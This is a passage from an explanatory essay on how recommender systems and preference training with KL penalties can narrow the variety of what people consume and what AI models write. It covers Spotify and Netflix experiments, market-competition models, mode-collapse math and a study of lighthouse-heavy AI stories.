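Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of a person's listening in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who plays only true crime has an entropy of 0, and someone who divides their time equally between two categories has an entropy of 0.69. Average entropy was 11.5% lower among listeners with personal selections. But these listeners differed more from one another, by about 6% on a measure of how far each person's mix of categories is from the average mix.

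The 11.5% figure compares groups that weren't strictly alike, because the personal shelf attracted listeners whom the popular one didn't. In a later version of the study, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and found almost the same drop, 11.3%. They also found that the effects faded quickly after the experiment ended.

Holtz and colleagues use an example with four users to explain how the two kinds of diversity can move in opposite directions. With genres of fiction it looks like this:

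| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Romance | Romance and westerns |
| Second reader | Westerns | Romance and westerns |
| Third reader | Horror | Romance and westerns |
| Fourth reader | Fantasy | Romance and westerns |
| Genres per reader | 1 | 2 |
| Genres read by the group | 4 | 2 |

Moving from A to B gives each reader more variety but reduces variety across the group, which is roughly what happened to film buyers at the retailer. Moving from B to A has the opposite effect, as happened at Spotify.

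Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagree because they used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. The experiments' control groups also differed, which may matter just as much. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of hits shared by everyone of the same age, gender and country. A shared list pushes people toward pattern B, so almost any personal list will make them less alike by comparison. The Spotify experiment therefore shows that personal recommendations make an audience less uniform than a shared list of hits does, but not whether they make it less uniform than no recommendations would.

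*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) compared the songs that more than 100 million users found for themselves with those that came from personalized playlists, radio stations and similar sources. For the great majority of users, the songs they found themselves were more varied. Users whose listening broadened over a year also tended to rely less on recommendations. The study was observational, and Anderson and colleagues point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same.

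They also found that among people who listened equally often, those with broad tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify. If variety keeps them subscribed, a company optimizing for next year's subscriptions should recommend more varied music than one optimizing for the next click. But perhaps devoted music lovers both listen widely and keep their subscriptions, in which case recommending variety to everyone else would do little to retain them.

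### What better recommendations do

Recommenders have improved a great deal since the 2013 retail experiment. In early 2025, Netflix tested its recent improvements on 8.6 million subscribers. For 60 days, one group kept the old recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements increased total viewing and moved some of it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. The least popular titles gained almost nothing.

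They explain that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little information about who would like something else. Suppose 300 of 1,000 subscribers would most enjoy a certain courtroom drama, and 20 would most enjoy a documentary about moss. If an improved recommender can identify 60% of the drama's natural audience instead of 50%, the drama reaches 30 more of those subscribers. Identifying 40% of the documentary's audience instead of 10% is a much bigger technical advance, but the documentary reaches only six more. The hits gain little because the recommender was already showing them to everyone who might want them.

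An earlier study, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the viewing records of two million American subscribers to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender:

| Replacement | Change in viewing | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, which Netflix used a decade earlier | −4% | Large decrease |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% | Large decrease |
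| Random titles | −16% | Very small increase |

These figures come from a statistical model of viewers' choices, and Netflix did not try the replacements. The model predicted the results of a separate experiment on recommendations fairly well. Netflix employed everyone who wrote the 2026 study and nearly everyone who wrote this one, and has an interest in showing that its recommender does more than promote a few hits. Still, the findings agree with the Spotify experiment, in that matching works to individual tastes spreads an audience out more than showing everyone the most popular works.

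Both Netflix studies compare one set of recommendations with another, so they don't contradict Lee and Hosanagar's finding that sales were more concentrated with a simple recommender than with none. Comparing users of streaming services with non-users is harder because people aren't randomly assigned to use them. Coavoux and Aussant (2025) matched users with similar non-users in a 2018 French survey and found that users had more varied tastes in music, films and especially television, but curious people may be more likely to subscribe in the first place. *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?*, a research summary from the Marketing Science Institute, reports that streaming makes listeners more alike and favours promoted artists, but leaves the overall variety of music people play about the same.

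### Visible popularity

Even without a recommender, a shop can influence its customers by showing them what others bought. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, an experiment in which 14,341 people could listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers ran several copies of the version with download counts at the same time, each with its own counts, so they could compare how the same songs did in each.

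When people could see the download counts, the most popular songs had a larger lead, and it was harder to predict which songs they would be. Both effects grew when the researchers strengthened the influence of the counts. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly. But a few early downloads could determine whether an ordinary song became a hit or a flop.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

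A download count therefore partly reflects earlier download counts. This complicates step 1 of the argument under test, in which publishers measure what their audience likes. It also means that authors who imitate a bestseller may misjudge what readers want. Suppose twenty equally good novels come out in one month, and one about a lighthouse keeper gets ahead by luck and becomes a bestseller. If other authors take its success as proof that readers want lighthouses, the next year's novels will be more alike, even though readers never cared much about lighthouses.

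The songs in Music Lab stayed the same, as did the products and podcasts in the other experiments. To predict how the works themselves might change, economists and computer scientists use models in which authors compete for readers.

### Why two authors may write the same book

The economist Harold Hotelling published the best-known model of this kind in 1929. He described shops along a street, but the model applies equally well to novels. In that version, readers are spread evenly along a line from 0 (a taste for the darkest romances) to 100 (a taste for the sunniest). Two authors each choose a point on the line, and every reader picks the nearer book.

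If the authors choose 25 and 75, each gets half the readers. But the first author can gain readers by writing something sunnier. At 65, she is the closest author to everyone below 70, the midpoint between 65 and 75, so she gets 70% of the readers. The second author then has a reason to move to the darker side of her, and they keep leapfrogging until both are at 50, where neither gains by moving.

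Each author again has half the readers, but now they write the same book. Readers are worse off because the average distance between a reader's taste and the nearest book has doubled, from 12.5 to 25.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- There are only two authors. With four, the stable arrangement is a pair at 25 and a pair at 75, so the market supports two kinds of romance. With three, no arrangement is stable, because the author in the middle always ends up squeezed and moves.
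- Authors don't compete on price. That is true in Kindle Unlimited, where another book costs the subscriber nothing. If authors set their own prices, two identical books can compete only by getting cheaper, which gives each author a reason to be different.
- Readers always take the nearest book, however little it suits them. If readers who love very dark romances would rather watch television than read a middling one, an author loses them by moving to the centre.

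### Eighty readers and twenty

Real tastes are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 80 of 100 readers like a popular genre and the other 20 like a niche one. Each reads one book, only in the genre they like, and authors in the same genre share its readers equally.

If 80 readers want the popular genre and 20 want a niche one, two authors who both write in the popular genre get 40 readers each. Neither gains by moving to the niche, so its 20 readers get nothing, even though an author could easily write for them. With five authors in the popular genre, each gets only 16 readers, so one of them can gain by moving to the niche and getting all 20 there. The four who stay then have 20 each as well.

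| Authors | In the popular genre | In the niche | Readers per popular author | Readers per niche author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 40 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 26.7 | none |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The niche becomes worthwhile when it has more readers than an author's share of the popular genre:

niche readers > popular readers ÷ number of authors

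Here that means more than four authors, because with exactly four, an author would get 20 readers in either genre. If tastes were more alike, with 95 readers in the popular genre and five in the niche, it would take more than 19 authors.

The niche readers also have to find the book. If only half of them ever hear of it, an author who writes for the niche gets 10 readers instead of 20, and no author switches to the niche until there are more than eight authors. If only a quarter hear of it, no author switches until there are more than 16. An author may stay with the popular formula even though plenty of people want something else, because no one can tell those people that the other book exists.

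The example assumes that each author writes one book and competes with all the others. A single publisher with two books would put one in each genre, since that would attract all 100 readers instead of 80. So having few producers leads to convergence when they are rivals with few books each, but not necessarily when one company sells many books. A single AI model that answers millions of people differs from both, because it can write a new story for each of them.

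### Competing on quality

In the example, authors in a genre share its readers equally, but a platform's recommender may send nearly all of them to the best book. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, analyses such a market, in which producers choose both the type and the quality of their content.

Whether authors end up with one shared style depends partly on how much effort it takes to please two audiences at once. Suppose one group of readers wants romance, another wants suspense, and neither cares about what the other wants. An author can write a good romance, a good thriller, or a book that is both. If the combined book takes less than twice the effort of a good romance, writing for both groups makes sense, and every author will aim at the same mixture. If it takes more than twice the effort, perhaps because each extra improvement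 to a book is harder than the last, an author does better to specialize.

Similar tastes favour a single style here as well. When much of what pleases one group also pleases the other, a compromise gives up less of what each group likes.

The paper proves that producers who all make the same kind of content earn no profit, because each has to keep improving its work to stay ahead of the others until the effort costs as much as the readers bring in. Producers who specialize face less competition in each genre and can make a profit. That gives them a reason to work in different genres, although it may not be good for readers in every respect, because a producer with little competition has less need to improve its work.

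### How accurately the recommender matches

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron and Krauth, 2022) studies an "exposure game" in which creators try to get a recommender to show their work to as many people as possible. When applied to film and music data, the model predicted that the diversity of what creators would produce depends strongly on how much the algorithm explores, meaning how often it shows people something other than its best guess.

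A variation on the 80-and-20 example gives one reason. This time, all 100 readers take whatever the app shows them, and there are ten authors. For any reader, the app is a certain number of times more likely to pick a given book in their favourite genre than a given book in the other one. That number measures how accurate the matching is. If all ten authors write in the popular genre, each gets ten readers. One author is thinking of moving to the niche:

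| How strongly the app favours the reader's genre | Popular-genre readers the mover would get | Niche readers the mover would get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 5 times | 1.7 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 10 times | 0.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |

An author gains by moving to the niche genre only if the app matches readers to books accurately. An app that gives little weight to taste recommends popular-genre books to many niche readers and the niche book to some popular-genre readers. Authors then do best by writing what most people like, because the app spreads every book across the whole audience.

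Zhang's experiment supports the usual advice that recommenders should explore more, since a recommender can't detect a hidden taste without showing people something unexpected. But random exploration also makes matching less accurate, which weakens the reward for specializing. A platform might get most of the benefit by exploring mainly with new works and matching carefully once it's clear who likes them.

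### When to expect convergence

In the models, convergence is more likely when few authors compete, readers have similar tastes, and readers have trouble finding works that suit them. These conditions reinforce one another. With 80 mainstream readers and 20 niche readers, five authors are enough for one to write for the niche, but if only half the niche readers hear of the book, it takes nine.

Films released in thousands of cinemas come close to meeting these conditions. They are expensive, so only a few compete in any week, and a cinema can't show a different film to each person in the audience. Self-published e-books are far from meeting them, because thousands of authors compete and a subscriber who likes novels about video-game levels can search for them. The models therefore predict more variety among genres of e-books than among big films, which is consistent with the growth of new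 subgenres in self-publishing. Aridor and colleagues also cite research showing that digital markets have helped sustain production of medium-budget films, the kind that gained viewers in their own experiment.

Within a subgenre, however, readers have similar tastes, which is why it counts as a subgenre, so authors have less to gain by departing from what most of those readers like. That would produce the pattern McGurl's account of Amazon implies, with more variety overall but convergence within subgenres. Having many authors would work against this convergence, since some would find it worthwhile to write for a minority of the subgenre's readers, and that minority's preferences might eventually define a new subgenre.

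All these models assume that authors know what readers want, including readers for whom nobody has written yet. In the 80-and-20 example, the fifth author moves because she knows that 20 readers want a genre nobody writes. Real authors see sales charts, which can't show demand for a genre with no books. Authors who rely on the charts have the same problem as a recommender that learns only from choices among the works it already shows. They may keep sharing the 80 readers long after one of them could gain readers by switching genres.

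## Why would training on pooled preferences narrow a model's output?

Writers who compete for readers eventually spread out across genres, because a crowded genre leaves each of them too few readers. In preference training, however, a reward model gives the thousandth governess romance the same score as the first, so if romances score even slightly higher than ghost stories, a model can keep raising its average score by writing more romances. Only the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, works against this. How much variety remains depends on the size of the score differences relative to the penalty.

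### Where the training leads

For a single request, let r(y) be the score of a possible answer y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and π(y) its probability under the new model. In these symbols, the training objective of average score minus KL penalty becomes

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both averages weight each answer by π(y).

Now move a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. Calculus shows that this improves the objective if the following quantity is larger for A than for B:

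r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

As A becomes more common, its penalty grows and its quantity falls, while B's rises. Once the quantity is the same for every answer, no further move helps. Calling that shared value c and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z, which equals e^(c/β), makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the only optimum. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this distribution, so every other distribution does worse. DPO has the same optimum.

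Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Most of what follows comes from this ratio.

### Small leads and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that steady increases in a reward gap produce exponential increases in the probability ratio. Bradley-Terry scores make this easy to calculate, because e^(r(A) − r(B)) is simply the odds that A beats B. If six judges in ten prefer one story about the widower and his lodger, its odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5. If the reference model writes both stories equally often, the new ratio is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β:

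| β | Ratio of preferred story to the other | Share of preferred story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |

When six in ten judges prefer one of two stories, the model writes that story six times in ten at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues use 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. At that setting, a lead of 0.01 points makes one answer about 22,000 times as common as another that the reference model gave equally often. An answer with that lead would win 50.25% of comparisons, and it would take more than 100,000 comparisons to tell that apart from a tie. The output then concentrates on a few answers although many others would do as well, which is called mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that even a training algorithm that worked perfectly would produce mode collapse.

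If two answers have equal scores, the exponential factor is 1 and β drops out. If a reference model writes nine governess romances for every oil-rig romance, and judges like both equally, the trained model will keep the nine-to-one ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another reason for the lack of variety, but the imbalance existed before training, which only failed to correct it. Equal scores therefore can't explain why a trained model would have less variety than its reference model, beyond the loss of bad answers. The good answers become less varied only if a few of them score higher than the rest.

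### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace such differences to the judges. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before and find easily processed text more truthful and better written. Judges would then tend to choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They measure familiarity by the probability that the base model gives to a text, and add it to the reward:

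r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the extra term into π_ref(y)^(α/β). The optimum already contains one factor of π_ref(y), so the two combine:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When α is positive, the exponent on π_ref is greater than 1, so common answers become more common and rare ones rarer.

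Suppose a model can write three equally good plots, and its base probabilities are 0.5 for a governess romance, 0.3 for a western and 0.2 for a ghost story. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5. Raising the three probabilities to the fifth power gives 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, and dividing each by their sum, 0.034, gives about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Other values of α/β give:

| α/β | Governess romance | Western | Ghost story |
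|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |

Judges who slightly prefer the familiar will choose it when two plots are otherwise tied, and training magnifies that preference. This can narrow a model's output even if no judge dislikes ghost stories.

The calculation treats each plot as a single text, which overstates the advantage of the governess romance. A plot can have countless wordings, and the exponent applies to each one separately. If the romance has four times as many equally likely wordings as the ghost story, each of its wordings is less probable than a wording of the ghost story. With an exponent of 5, the ghost story then ends up about 2.6 times as common as the romance, although it started out less than half as common. So typicality bias makes wording more predictable, but it doesn't necessarily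 favour the most common plot.

### Testing for typicality bias

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They paired answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Across 6,874 pairs, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

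These estimates can't go straight into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the logarithm of probability over an answer's tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give 6.7. The test supports the direction of the bias, but it does not show that α/β is anywhere near 4, which would require a much smaller β.

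Two equally correct answers can differ in quality because one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be easier to predict. The problem is worse for stories, where correctness has little to do with quality.

An experiment in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate familiarity from quality. The researchers tried to get less predictable stories from a small model, either by making its word choice more random or by selecting the least predictable of its ordinary stories. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. In one, a river had vanished centuries ago but, a paragraph later, had only been erased from the map. Judges who reject such stories aren't showing a bias toward the familiar. A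 sample of eight pairs, some chosen as extreme cases, isn't enough to estimate how often this happens in real preference data.

Developers also use AI models as judges, which could create a loop: if training made a model's taste more conventional, using it to judge the next model would narrow that one further. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each copy judged which story was better in 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. No trained judge's estimated preference for the predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most. These results show no sign of a strong loop, but bigger models might behave differently.

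The typicality formula also assumes that, other things being equal, judges like a text less the more unfamiliar it is. Readers chose fan stories roughly this way, but some music research found that people preferred moderately unusual pieces. If judges of AI stories have similar tastes, they would reward familiarity less as stories became more predictable, and eventually penalize it. The optimum would then keep more variety than the formula suggests.

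### Judges who want different things

Output can narrow even if no judge is biased toward the familiar. Suppose a third of the judges love romances, a third love westerns and a third love ghost stories. The model can write all three genres, plus a compromise, perhaps a mild adventure with elements of each. Every judge ranks their favorite genre first, the compromise second and the other two genres tied for last.

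| Choice offered | Romance readers | Western readers | Ghost-story readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise or romance | Romance | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise wins 2 to 1 |
| Compromise or western | Compromise | Western | Compromise | Compromise wins 2 to 1 |
| Compromise or ghost story | Compromise | Compromise | Ghost story | Compromise wins 2 to 1 |
| Romance or western | Romance | Western | Split evenly | Tie |

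The other pairings of genres also end in ties. Judges in preference training usually see two answers at a time, and two-thirds of them choose the compromise in every pair that includes it. If they chose one story from all four at once, nobody would pick the compromise.

Odds of 2 to 1 put the compromise ln 2, or about 0.69 points, ahead of each genre. If the reference model writes all four stories equally often, training leads to these shares:

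| β | Compromise | Each of the three genres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% |

A rare compromise can also become the most common kind of story. If compromise stories make up 1% of the reference model's output and each genre makes up 33%, training with β at 0.1 raises the compromise's share to 91%.

Whether this is bad for readers depends on how much they like each story, which their choices don't reveal. Suppose each reader gets 10 points of enjoyment from their own genre and 1 from the others. If the compromise gives everyone 6 points, it's the best single story for a mixed audience, because any one genre would average 4. If it gives everyone 3 points, any one genre would be better on average. Readers would make the choices in the table in both cases, so training would produce the same model. Either way, a model told which group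 it was writing for could give every reader 10 points.

### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that covers this example. "Hidden context" is its term for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's group. When hidden context is present, a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. The compromise's count is 2/3. Each genre's count is 4/9, the average of 1/3 against the compromise and 1/2 against each of the other two genres.

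The proof that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give is short. If an answer won more often, on average, than its score predicted, raising the score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = Borda count of y

The left side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. This holds for unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to estimate scores for answers nobody has compared, and their errors can be unrelated to the Borda count.

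Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others strongly oppose. It can also overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a romance to a mystery, and the only other story is a clumsy imitation of the mystery, which everyone ranks just below the original. The romance beats each of the other stories 60% of the time. The mystery beats the romance only 40% of the time but always beats its imitation, so it averages 70% and wins. Without the imitation, the romance would have won. A model that writes many near-copies of one story can therefore change the scores of other stories without any judge changing their mind.

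Pooling can also override a minority's preferences when no compromise is available. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to omit the grant, which helps the majority slightly and hurts some poorer students badly.

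A crowded market rewards serving a niche, but the training objective doesn't. In the earlier market example with 80 readers for the popular genre and 20 for the niche, one of five authors writes for the niche. If the same 100 readers judge stories from a model that starts out writing both genres equally often, they favor the popular genre 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, training raises that ratio to the power of 10, so the trained model writes a niche story about once in a million.

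### Would another voting rule help?

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that developers can make training follow voting rules other than the Borda count by changing the loss function, the measure of error that fitting tries to reduce. The paper develops versions for the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority, and the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that agrees best with the judges' choices. But the compromise story beats every rival by a majority, so it would win under both. The three genres lose in this example because developers pool the readers and show them two stories at a time.

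Some developers strengthen the effect by having several judges vote on each pair and recording only the winner. With three randomly chosen readers, the compromise's chance of winning rises from 67% to 74%, and with a very large panel it approaches 100%. Recording only the winner removes the disagreement that might have protected the other genres. Halpern and colleagues report that many well-known training projects have used majority votes this way.

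Pooling narrows output when one group outnumbers the others or when some answer is nearly everyone's second choice. Disagreement alone does not narrow it. Without the compromise, the romance, western and ghost story would tie, and the model would keep writing them in its original proportions. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with most judges preferring romances to westerns, westerns to ghost stories and ghost stories to romances. If the cycle is perfectly symmetrical, all three answers get equal scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general assumptions, some such cycle becomes almost certain as the number of judges grows.

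### Collapse as a matter of degree

The exponential in the formula for the optimum is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability after training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents collapse to a single answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

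The disagreement with GX-Chen and colleagues is over how rare an answer can become before we call the output collapsed, not over the algebra. In the three-plot calculation, the probability of a ghost story falls from 20% to just under 1%. For someone who asks for ten stories, the chance of getting at least one ghost story falls from 89% before training to 9% afterwards. The model can still produce ghost stories, but many users will never see one unless they ask for it.

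The formula applies to each request separately, so preference training can only narrow what the request leaves open. A request for a ghost story rules out romances and westerns, whatever the judges thought of them in general, but it leaves open who the ghost is and whether it means any harm. If the request also specifies those details, training has less to narrow.

GX-Chen and colleagues find that variety in a model's responses to a given request depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, β, and on how differences in reward compare with differences in the reference probabilities. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and the same β can affect different models differently. Dymetman works this out for training in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. To get 90% of answers right, β should be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about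 0.45 if it is right half the time. So we can't use β alone to work out how much variety a company's model should have lost.

### When training misses the optimum

The formula describes the best possible result, but training may stop before reaching it or go somewhere else. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the way models learn adds a pressure of its own. Training reinforces answers that do better than average, and because the model produces common answers more often, training also reinforces them more often:

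push on an answer = its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model writes a good romance 50% of the time, an equally good western 30% of the time and nonsense the other 20%. Good stories earn a reward of 1 and nonsense earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each good story earns 0.2 more than that. Training reinforces each kind of story in proportion to its frequency times that margin, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the romance and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the western. The romance therefore becomes more common relative to the western, even though judges like the two equally.

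The resulting collapse may not be inevitable, as Sinha and colleagues call it, because their calculation leaves out the KL penalty, which they acknowledge opposes the pressure. The pressure can also weaken by itself. Once nonsense is down to 2% of the output, good stories are only 0.02 above average, so the romance's share grows much more slowly. A training run of ordinary length might stop well before the westerns disappear. Still, in one of their experiments, a standard training method had to find several equally rewarding regions of a small grid, and it put most of its probability on one, even with a bonus for randomness. Their remedy divides each reward by how common the answer already is, which restores the penalty for crowding that makes authors spread out.

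Dymetman attributes the narrowing to the limits of the model. With right-or-wrong rewards and a very weak penalty, the ideal result would be the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its right ones in their original proportions, which would preserve all the variety among right answers. But a model may be unable to represent that mixture, while it can easily learn to repeat one right answer.

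Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first symbol matches the last. Nine of the 27 sequences qualify. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol when choosing the third. It can still succeed reliably by repeating a single symbol. At β = 0.2, 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of its output, and at β = 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%. In the ideal mixture, the other six correct sequences would have made up about 49%.

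A writer who could remember only the previous sentence would have the same difficulty making a story's last line echo its first. Modern language models can look back over a whole story, so they don't have this limit, though Dymetman cites proofs that no model that writes one token at a time can represent some ideal mixtures. Even when Dymetman gave the toy model enough memory to represent the ideal mixture, training with a very weak penalty still made it collapse. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. So the order in which developers apply their settings can matter, as well as the settings themselves.

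Preference training may not cause all the narrowing in a finished assistant. The supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it can also change variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model either less or more varied than those examples, depending on the model and the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists other possible causes, including the fixed templates that mark the turns in a chat. Because a comparison between a base model and the finished assistant combines all these effects, researchers who want to isolate the effect of preferences need copies of the model from just before and just after preference training.

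## How uniform are the stories that AI models write?

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four AI models five versions of the open-ended request "Write a story", running each version 1,000 times per model. About half of the resulting 20,000 stories feature a lighthouse. In a typical lighthouse story, a keeper named Elias, who has done the job for forty years, climbs 212 steps to the lantern room every night.

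Of the AI stories, 88.3% contain at least one of eleven words: "lighthouse", three names (Elias, Mara and Elara) and seven occupations (keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor). Hamilton and Mimno picked these words because they were so common in the stories, so the figure was bound to be fairly high. A comparison with human writing better shows how odd the pattern is. The word "lighthouse" appears in 51.2% of the AI stories. People posted 272,600 stories on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members suggest ideas for others to write up, and only 235 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, mention a lighthouse.

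The forum stories were more varied partly because people were responding to many different ideas. A stricter comparison would ask several thousand people for a story with no further instructions. They might repeat one another too, but it would be very surprising if half of them chose a lighthouse.

The models also differ from one another more than the overall figure suggests. These are the rates per million words:

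| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Stories by one model resemble each other more closely than stories by different companies' models do. Claude, Gemini, GPT and OLMo all overuse the word "lighthouse", but the name Elias mostly comes from Gemini, Mara from GPT and Elara from OLMo. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

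### Searching the training data for lighthouses

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the words in OLMo 3's training data, which the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes. The words are rare in the web text used to train the base model. "Lighthouse" appears about five times per million words in the fiction in that text, roughly as often as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

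They then looked at the post-training data, using a program to pick out the stories. It found 78,958, of which 3,053, or about 4%, contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with any of the eleven words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| RL | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Word frequency in OLMo's post-training stories doesn't explain the effect. "Lighthouse" occurs about ten times per million words in those stories and 1,959 times per million in the stories OLMo writes, nearly 200 times as often.

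In theory, preference training could magnify a rare kind of story this much. Suppose 4% of a reference model's stories contained one of the eleven words, and β was 0.1. By the formula for the optimum, that share would rise to 88% if those stories received about half a point more reward than the others. With that advantage, they would win about 63% of comparisons with other stories, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

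The published counts don't show whether the judges had such a preference, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected stories, training on those pairs would do little to make the model write more of them. The rising percentages are also weaker evidence than they look. SFT has the lowest rate but the most stories, so it supplied over twice as many examples with the eleven words as DPO and RL combined. In RL the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a story stored with the RL data may never have served as an example.

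Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contain adult content or crude humour. Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that if alignment training teaches a model to avoid copyrighted characters and sex, the model may fall back on the most harmless stories it has seen. They leave testing this to future work. One of the highest rates of the eleven words, 22.8%, does occur in a set of safety examples, but that set contains only 101 stories. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the model would choose a lighthouse over another harmless place, such as a farm or a school.

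A simpler possibility is that the overall frequency is the wrong measure. A story written for someone who asked for a particular cartoon character teaches the model little about what to write when a request specifies nothing. Lighthouse stories are most concentrated among the generic fiction in OLMo's data. If they make up a large share of the answers to requests as open as "Write a story", the model may be copying its examples more faithfully than the 4% figure implies. Counting the lighthouse stories among only those answers would settle this.

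### Repeated plots

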